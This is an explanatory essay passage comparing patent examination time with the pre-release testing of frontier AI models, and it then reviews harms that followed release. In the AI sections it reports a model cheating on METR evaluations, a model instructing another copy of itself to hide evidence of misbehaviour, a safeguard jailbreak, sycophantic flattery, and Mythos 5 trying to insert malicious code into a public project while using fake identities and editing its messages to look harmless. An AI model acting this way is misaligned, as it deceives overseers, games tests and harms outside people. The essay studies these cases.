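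Lemley supposed that the office doubled its 18 hours of review per application. Examiners would raise more objections for lawyers to answer, so he assumed that a typical new application would cost $30,000 instead of $20,000. Even with 10% fewer applications, that would add $1.52 billion a year. Lemley also assumed that the office would issue 10% fewer patents, which would save 10% of the $2.62 billion spent annually on patent lawsuits and licensing, or $262 million. If the extra hours instead prevented 46% of those disputes, the saving would be $1.21 billion, still less than the added cost.

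### Promotions that cut an examiner's hours

Lemley had to guess how many patents the extra hours would stop. It later became possible to estimate this because the patent office gives examiners roughly 10% to 15% less time per application with each promotion. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the time allowed falls from 45.1 hours at pay grade GS-7 to 23.4 at GS-14. For simple tools such as hammers, it falls from 19.7 to 10.2.

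Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through these promotions in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, using 1.4 million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. The same examiner granted patents 13% to 29% more often at GS-14 than at GS-7. With five more years of data, their preferred estimate of the increase was 27%, or 19 percentage points. Examiners with fewer hours also searched less for prior art and made fewer of the most time-consuming rejections.

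This design largely avoids the selection problem that weakens the drug studies, because the Patent Office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical group and does not give senior examiners better ones. Frakes and Wasserman also controlled for years of experience, since examiners might grant more patents as they learn the job. The grant rate rose with every promotion, including the early ones, so the weaker supervision of senior examiners, who can sign decisions themselves, probably does not explain the whole increase.

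### Whether the extra patents were mistakes

Frakes and Wasserman tested whether examiners with more hours granted fewer patents because they were rejecting good inventions. They looked at American patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents granted by examiners at GS-14, who get fewer hours per application, were seven percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those granted at GS-7, a relative drop of about 16%.

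These figures imply that both offices approved about 44% of the GS-7 patents. The rise in the grant rate suggests that the extra grants made up between a fifth and just over a quarter of the GS-14 patents. If so, both offices would have approved fewer than one in five of the extra patents. That is good evidence that many of them were weak, although the benchmark is harsh, since more than half of the GS-7 patents, which had the most examination time, also failed to meet it.

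Applications that an examiner handled at GS-14 also led to 78% more lawsuits than those the same examiner handled at GS-7, a much larger increase than in grants. Lawsuits do not prove that a patent is invalid, because valuable patents attract them too. According to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, applicants were no more likely to appeal against rejections by hurried examiners, so haste seems to produce mainly wrong grants. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who runs out of time to build a case against it has to grant it.

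### The 2019 calculation

In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Frakes and Wasserman (2019) used these estimates to redo Lemley's comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. They calculated that doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and save $904 million.

| Item | Calculation | Before adjustment | Final figure | Per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of examiners' time | 430,056 applications × 17.9 hours × about $86 | $660 million | $660 million | $1,536 |
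| Saving on lawsuits | 2,436 fewer × $234,761 | $572 million | $491 million | $1,142 |
| Saving on challenges at the Patent Office | 272 fewer × about $452,500 | $123 million | $112 million | $260 |
| Saving on applications | 430,056 × 0.56 fewer rounds × $2,500 | $602 million | $301 million | $700 |
| Total savings | | | $904 million | $2,102 |

The lawsuit figure counts each patent in each lawsuit separately. An average lawsuit costs $539,949 and involves about 2.3 patents, which gives $234,761 per patent. If halving examination hours raises lawsuits by 78%, doubling the hours should cut them by 44%, because 1 − 1/1.78 is 0.44. That would remove 2,436 of an expected 5,561 patent-lawsuit pairs a year and save $572 million. Because the suits would come years after the examination, Frakes and Wasserman discount the saving at 3% a year, to $491 million.

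Companies can also challenge a patent before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB), a tribunal inside the Patent Office. The same method predicts that these challenges would fall by 272, from 378. This estimate is much less certain because few cases reach the board.

The third saving comes from fewer rounds of rejection and reply between examiner and applicant. Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners with more time needed 0.56 fewer rounds per application, perhaps because their first rejections were better. At $2,500 in lawyers' fees per round, that would save $602 million. They counted only half of that amount because they had doubts about the method.

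Secondary accounts differ because some quote the unadjusted figures. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* puts the lawsuit saving at nearly $572 million and at one point gives $602 million as the overall annual saving. The $602 million is only the application saving before Frakes and Wasserman halved it. The discounted savings on lawsuits and PTAB challenges happen to total almost the same amount, $603 million.

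### The assumption that matters most

Changing one assumption at a time shows where the result is fragile.

| Change | Savings | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $904 million | $660 million | $244 million |
| Discount future savings at 7% | $803 million | $660 million | $143 million |
| No saving on PTAB challenges | $792 million | $660 million | $132 million |
| Lowest of the published lawsuit estimates | $698 million | $660 million | $38 million |
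| No saving on applications | $603 million | $660 million | −$57 million |

The conclusion holds under every change to the litigation figures but fails without the saving on applications. That saving can be small, since a reduction of about 0.05 rounds per application would be enough. But applicants' costs might rise instead. An increase of about $570 per application above what Frakes and Wasserman assume would eliminate the whole gain, and Lemley assumed an increase of $10,000 for a new application.

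The evidence on this point is thin. The 0.56 figure covers only applications that went through fewer than three rounds. To see whether longer examination would make each round more expensive, Frakes and Wasserman looked at 2010, when the office gave every examiner two more hours per application. Lawyers' typical fees for answering a rejection stayed flat or fell between 2008 and 2012. But the extra two hours increased examination time by only about 12%, and lawyers might respond differently if the time doubled.

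Applicants' costs also explain most of the disagreement with Lemley. If the extra hours cut Lemley's $2.62 billion in lawsuit and licensing costs by 44%, they would save about $1.15 billion. That is less than the $1.52 billion he estimated the extra hours would cost, so better data on lawsuits could not have reversed his conclusion without a lower estimate of what applicants would pay.

The $660 million may also be too low. It covers examiners' pay, benefits and some other costs, or $1,536 per application. The office put its full average cost of examining an application at about $4,200 in 2016, according to Wasserman (2019) in *Promoting the Useful Arts*. Some of that would not double with the hours, but if more than half did, the added cost would exceed the $2,102 saving.

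Finally, the calculation extrapolates beyond the data for junior examiners. Doubling hours would give GS-14 examiners, who make about 59% of the decisions, roughly the hours they had at GS-7. But it would give GS-7 examiners twice as long as any examiner in their field had in the data, and that increase would probably catch fewer mistakes than the doubling from GS-14 to GS-7 hours.

### Objections and later evidence

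The calculation requires only that examiners catch more invalid patents than they do now. It does not require an examination costing $10,000 to $20,000 to match a court challenge costing $1 million, which Gene Quinn, a patent attorney who founded IPWatchdog, rightly objected could never happen. Quinn's doubts about staffing are more serious, because the patent office already struggles to hire and keep good examiners. Jotwell also published doubts that the office could find thousands more of similar quality.

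Without more staff, longer examinations would lengthen the queue. IPWatchdog's *Stewart Says USPTO Wants Early Validity Challenges, Not Late IPRs* (2025) reports that 806,000 applications were waiting for examination in June 2025. That is almost two years of work at the 430,056 decisions a year used in the calculation, and doubling the hours spent on each application with the same staff would make it almost four.

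The calculation leaves out some costs of both strict and lax examination. Stricter examiners would probably reject some good inventions, while invalid patents can raise prices, discourage competitors and let their owners demand payment from companies that would rather settle than go to court. Lemley estimated that longer examination could prevent at most $443 million a year in settlement payments. Adding close to that amount to the savings would make the case for more hours much stronger.

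Wasserman explains in *Senator Tillis Questions for Professor Wasserman* that they chose to analyze a doubling of examiners' time to match Lemley's calculation. They did not recommend doubling and do not think it is the best increase. They would give more time mainly to senior examiners, until an application's chance of success no longer depended on the examiner's grade. As in the stopping rule described earlier, the first extra hours should be the most valuable, so a smaller increase could pay off even if doubling did not.

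Part of the 2019 saving has probably shrunk. IPWatchdog's *A Seismic Shift at the USPTO* (2025) reports that PTAB is accepting fewer challenges, so longer examination would now prevent fewer of them. Challengers have turned instead to asking the office to re-examine patents it has already granted, and these requests hit a record in the third quarter of 2025.

More time may also achieve little if examiners have little incentive to use it well. *Intellectual Property*, a report by the US Congress's audit agency (GAO), found that an examiner can pass the quality assessment even if every piece of reviewed work contains an error. Patent Office data show that about 16% of patents failed at least one of the four legal requirements in the 2023 financial year.

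The most promising later work focuses on patents that are likely to matter. In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Wasserman and Frakes (2023) found that short examinations led to weak "secondary" drug patents, which cover additional features of a drug and can delay cheaper generic versions. According to a seminar summary from the Max Planck Institute (2020), the benefits of closer examination greatly outweighed the costs.

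*What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) found that drug patents that were later litigated already differed from other drug patents during examination. Among the litigated patents, however, the valid and invalid ones had similar examination records. The office could therefore tell which applications deserved more attention, but not which of them would lead to invalid patents. Examiners also copied and pasted rejections, which is a reason to doubt that more hours alone would help.

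Adding hours only to the applications most likely to be disputed could be worth far more than adding hours to all of them. If the office could identify a tenth of applications that would lead to half of the later disputes, doubling the hours for those alone would cost about $66 million and save about $300 million on lawsuits and PTAB challenges, even with no saving on applications. Lemley favoured a version of this, borrowed from Japan, in which the office would examine an invention only when its owner asked, and the owner could not enforce the patent until then.

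### What applies to product safety

The promotion studies are good evidence that the hours a reviewer spends on an application matter, separately from how long it waits. But the effect of too few hours depends on who has the burden of proof. A patent examiner who runs out of time has to grant the patent, whereas an FDA reviewer has been able to keep the drug off the market since 1962. Too little review time at the FDA could therefore delay or block good drugs as well as let bad ones through.

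A small number of products also cause much of the later cost in other sectors, as Vioxx, the DePuy hip and the 737 MAX did. That supports closer review of products that many people will use, where a regulator can identify them in advance. It doesn't justify light review of the rest, because a dangerous drug can injure its first users before anyone has reason to investigate. Most bad patents, by contrast, do no damage because nobody enforces them, and a court can cancel one that causes trouble.

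Waiting also does less harm in the case of patents. A patent is a right to exclude competitors, not a permission to sell, so an inventor can usually sell a product while the application is pending, and no patient goes untreated because of the wait. The 2019 calculation could therefore compare salaries with legal fees and leave out injuries and lost treatment, which are the largest items in any similar calculation for drugs.

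## Testing of frontier AI models before release, 2023 to 2026

A company in the United States does not need a regulator's approval to release a frontier AI model. It tests the model itself and may give outside testers early access, usually under a private agreement. The closest equivalent to review length is therefore how long outside testers have a model before its release. Since 2025, that has mostly been a few days to four weeks.

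### What the tests cover

The developer does most of the testing and publishes the results in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether the company's new models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest model, Sol, found bugs in the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, along with building blocks for exploiting them. Sol did not build a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI rated its hacking ability "High" instead of "Critical", the top level on the company's scale.

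OpenAI also tried to predict how Sol would behave in ordinary use. It had Sol rewrite the last reply in past conversations between users and the previous model, GPT-5.5, then used software to label the results. From this it estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment. OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the result with real use, and found that the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

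This kind of simulation can find uncommon failures quickly. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 replies, 300,000 rewritten replies give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. But the conversations come from people using an older model, so they leave out anything users will try only after a more capable model exists.

Testers also look for ways around a model's safeguards, which is called red-teaming. A "jailbreak" is a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to do something its developer meant to block, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip for automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6. Nearly 1,000 such chips could do that in a month, so a test's length in weeks is a poor guide to how much testing took place.

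Outside evaluators repeat some of this work and add their own tests. METR, a non-profit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio tests models for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, also test models before release.

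### What takes the time

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators need time mainly to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, build the software that lets it use tools, and repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. Running a finished test can be quick, but with three weeks or less, evaluators usually have to rely on existing methods and find only the obvious problems. They can then miss a dangerous ability because they haven't worked out how to get the model to show it.

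This is plausible, but Charnock and colleagues draw on evaluators' experience and do not compare long and short tests of the same model. They also assume that a longer test has the same number of staff, so more weeks mean more expert hours. Nobody has separated hours from waiting time in AI evaluations, as the patent studies did for patents.

One case does support them. Apollo Research received a first version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, twelve days before its release. Apollo decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on schedule, which a drug company could not have done with a drug whose trial was unfinished.

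Testers also need enough access to the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish "black-box" access, in which testers can only send requests and read the answers, from "white-box" access, in which they can examine and retrain the model. White-box access can expose abilities that ordinary questioning misses, but it also makes the developer's technology easier to steal. An extra month of black-box testing may therefore reveal less than a week of testing with better access.

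METR (2026) ran into a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. The tests estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | Plausible range |
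|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of existing models based instead on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend in AI. Running the same tasks for another month would not have narrowed the range much. METR needed tasks on which the model could not cheat, or a better way to decide what counted as cheating.

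### How long testers have had

The table shows how long outside testers had with each model before release. The figures up to GPT-5.5 come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation that an AI model researched and miclchen spot-checked. The compilation quotes the underlying document for each figure.

| Model and release date | Tester | Time before release | Who states it |
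|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | About 7 months from the start of recruitment | Company |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Company |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside experts | About 2.5 months | Inferred from company's dates |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most work done in 1 week | METR |
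| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Company |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or 3 weeks | Company, METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks of access, 3 weeks of work | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | At most 7 days | Company |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Company |
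| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Company |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Company |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | US government, UK AISI and others | "Weeks" | Company |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Trusted partners and outside testers | 13 days of limited release, after earlier tests | Company |

The drop from seven months to a few days partly reflects differences in what the figures measure. The GPT-4 figure starts when OpenAI began recruiting experts, and individual testers may have had the model for less time. Most of the later figures each cover a single evaluator. METR's access grew from about a week in early 2025 to four weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two. The table also omits models whose developers never disclosed a testing time, and those models may have had less testing or none.

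Press reports nevertheless suggest that testing time at OpenAI really did fall. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing people familiar with the tests, that GPT-4's testers had had six months, while some testers of the forthcoming o3 had less than a week. The time varied by tester, and METR had about three weeks with o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. That is a single anonymous recollection, but if it is right, GPT-4o's testers had just enough time, and every later testing period with a definite length would have been too short.

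Developers release new models so often that even a month's delay matters. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5, and four weeks of testing after development had finished would have taken up more than a third of that gap. Companies can avoid much of this delay by letting evaluators start earlier, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, whose testers received several unfinished versions. But the version they test may then differ from the one the public gets.

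### The European standard of 20 business days

An appendix to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes a testing period of "at least 20 business days" as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Signing the code is voluntary, and its wording allows shorter tests. Charnock and colleagues at one point call the 20 days a requirement, which is stronger than the code's wording.

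Among the models in the table that were released after the code and have a definite testing time, only GPT-5 was tested for at least twenty business days, or four weeks. METR had access to it from July 10 to August 7, 2025. UK AISI had access to Claude Opus 4.6 for less than a sixth of that time.

Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so even a longer test just before release can come too late. METR took this into account when it assessed GPT-5, because some of the dangers it studies could arise before the public has access. OpenAI's researchers were already relying heavily on GPT-5.6 during internal testing. For its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a check for unwanted behaviour, called an alignment evaluation, that had to be done before internal use. For risks inside the company, the timing of that check matters more than the length of any later review.

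### Early access for the US government

OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, since 2024. Both companies renegotiated their agreements in May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some of them of unreleased models. Testing was voluntary, and Congress had not given the centre a permanent legal basis. CAISI had one week each to test Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

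On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that created a second route. It directs officials to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026), a lobbying firm's analysis.

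The 30 days come before a developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which may be earlier than the public release that some news reports cite. If a company gave the government the full 30 days and then gave selected partners two weeks, the public would wait more than six weeks. The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit.

Officials had until August 1, 60 days, to write the framework. The White House confirmed on August 3 that it was finished but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, and *The Information* reported in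 early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

Outsiders cannot tell how long the US government's tests take in practice, or what happens if a model does badly. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments, so a model could pass them and still have dangerous knowledge of biology or a tendency to deceive its users.

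### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards to block dangerous requests about hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. The government issued the directive under its export control powers. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive did not specify the security concern.

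According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on older models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the technique gave attackers nothing new, although Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion.

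Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None found a universal jailbreak. The Amazon technique was much narrower, and Anthropic thinks such techniques probably can't be eliminated. Another month of testing might have found this technique but still left others undiscovered.

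The two sides disagreed about how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model, and more testing time could not have settled that. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. With such a scale, developers and governments could know in advance which findings justify withdrawing a model, but only if the government agreed to use it.

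Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

The return came with conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) cites a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. The order expressly did not create a licensing requirement, but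 a developer that refuses early access now has reason to fear that the government might restrict its model after release.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through something closer to pre-market review. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners and shared their identities with the government. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described the step as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. But the government had just shut down a competitor's newest models, so refusing would have been risky.

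The general release followed on July 9, 13 days later. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, cites an Axios report that the White House had cleared it after technical testing and discussions with OpenAI's executives. OpenAI continued its own tests during the interval. In *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI calls the whole evaluation period its most extensive yet and says that work with partners during the preview strengthened the safeguards, but it does not specify which weaknesses the extra 13 days revealed. The benefit of the delay is therefore as hard to judge as its cost.

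OpenAI objected to making such a process the "long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from users and from people who defend computer systems. A model that can find a vulnerability helps a defender fix it, so a delay can leave systems exposed for longer if attackers have other tools.

### What the delays cost and what anyone published

In its announcements, neither company gave a figure for the revenue it lost or the benefits its users missed. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, describes disruption to businesses around the world that depend on these models but does not estimate its cost.

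Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a typical user lost less than if all access to AI had been cut off. OpenAI published test scores that give a rough sense of the difference between Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the obvious replacement. Fable 5 scored 59.9 to Opus 4.8's 55.7 on a broad index of ability, and 80% to 69% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks, where a programmer would have noticed the gap. Anthropic probably lost less revenue than Fable 5 would have earned in those 19 days, since some customers would have switched to its older models, though others may have gone to competitors.

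Some of the disruption to users has also continued after the withdrawal ended. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. When that happens, Fable 5 users get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Before launch, Anthropic had already set the safeguards to block many harmless requests.

The government published no technical finding to justify either restriction. Londoño complained in mid-July that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic's account makes the withdrawal harder to understand, because the old safeguards were in place on June 12.

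The published findings about GPT-5.6 came from OpenAI and METR. OpenAI reported that in programming tasks the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though it rarely did. METR reported that the model had cheated, and described incidents OpenAI had shared with it, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and disclosed these problems. It would worry more about a later model that behaved better, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR considers this impossible to check in an ordinary pre-release test, because checking requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

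METR also warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. It had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information.

### Disclosure laws and voluntary audits

Three states regulate frontier developers without requiring approval before a release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers'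 *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

The federal government has asked for audits sooner, but only as a voluntary commitment. On September 29, 2026, several companies signed a White House accord, agreeing to monitor their models during training and use and to have outside auditors check that the monitoring works. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. At a meeting on December 3, signatories including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards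 for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

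## Harms and corrections after AI models were released

Audits and pre-release tests are useful only if they catch the problems that later hurt people. Three cases have enough public detail to check whether testing caught the problem. An update made ChatGPT flatter its users, families blame the same chatbot for several deaths, and a model attacked a real software project during a British government test. In each case, a different kind of test would probably have helped more than longer testing.

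### The update that flattered users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of its GPT-4o model. The new version was sycophantic, or excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI saw the problem by Sunday, April 27. That night it changed the model's standing instructions in ChatGPT, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

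The fault came from training. OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers on several measures and adjusting it to produce more answers like those that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI thinks the new score, combined with other changes, reduced the effect of the main score, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately.

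OpenAI had put the update through four kinds of check.

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None measured flattery |
| Safety tests | Did not block the launch | Mostly about malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | Users can like being flattered |
| Hands-on use by experts | Some felt the model was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval |

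Running the same checks for longer would have helped little. A longer trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but that approval was part of the cause of the model's flattery. OpenAI's experts had already warned it, and it overruled them. A test for flattery would probably have exposed the fault, and OpenAI has since added one. Such tests are cheap for a large developer. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a broad set of AI tests, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of chip time for the open ones.

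Wide use exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days, but it wasn't needed to find the problem, because a handful of experts had already noticed something wrong. Wide use matters more for finding rare harms. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A harm that affects one user in a million would reach about 500 of them, while a trial with 10,000 users would have a 1% chance of including anyone affected.

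Any review limited to major new models would also have missed the update. OpenAI expected it to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It was one of five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, so a regulator would have had to examine a new version every two or three months to catch this kind of fault.

### Lawsuits over deaths

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, accuses the company of designing a defective product and failing to warn users about it. The family's lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". In a similar case, Cedric Lacey, whose son Amaurie died at 17, alleges that OpenAI bypassed meaningful safety testing of GPT-4o and designed it to mirror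 users' emotions and prolong conversations, according to his lawyers' summary (Tech Justice Law, *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*).

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In a court filing, it said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product.

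The litigation has grown since then. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that Raine, Lacey and ten other cases were grouped before one court in San Francisco. Eight of the 12 appear in the plaintiffs' motion, and five of those concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports that a judge ruled in April 2026 that this case could go ahead alongside a related state suit.

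Survivors of a school shooting in Canada have also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan it. They filed 30 more suits in September (Field, 2026, *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting*). OpenAI replied in November that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

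State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. They also allege that it released one model after another with too little safety testing. The families' cases were still in progress on December 1, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, and there was no reported settlement in Raine.

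Even if the allegation of rushed testing is true, more time might not have prevented these deaths. GPT-4o's outside testers had about two and a half months, though they worked with unfinished versions. The harm these families describe developed over many conversations between the model and one person, and few tests covered anything like that. Weidinger and colleagues cite a review that found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations accounted for how people and models interact.

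The length of the conversations used to test a model matters more than the length of the testing period. A tester could spend six months asking single questions about suicide and never learn how the model responds to someone who returns to it every night. Software that simulates such a user could produce hundreds of long conversations in a day, but it can't show how those conversations would affect a real person. That requires studies that follow people over time, and Weidinger and colleagues say there are too few of them.

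Even wide use may not reveal whether a chatbot contributes to suicides. If ChatGPT's 500 million users died by suicide at roughly the world average rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, there would be about 45,000 deaths a year without any contribution from the chatbot. If it raised or lowered the risk by 1%, the difference of 450 deaths a year would not show up in national statistics. Chat records can show what the model wrote before a death, but a court still has to judge whether the person would have died anyway.

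### The British test that reached real people

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test models' hacking abilities. Each model had to break into a network and retrieve a protected piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by seven models. In ten of them, the models took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

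In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI noticed only because the model was sending data through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. UK AISI stopped everything within about an hour of noticing, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier. It found no resulting harm.

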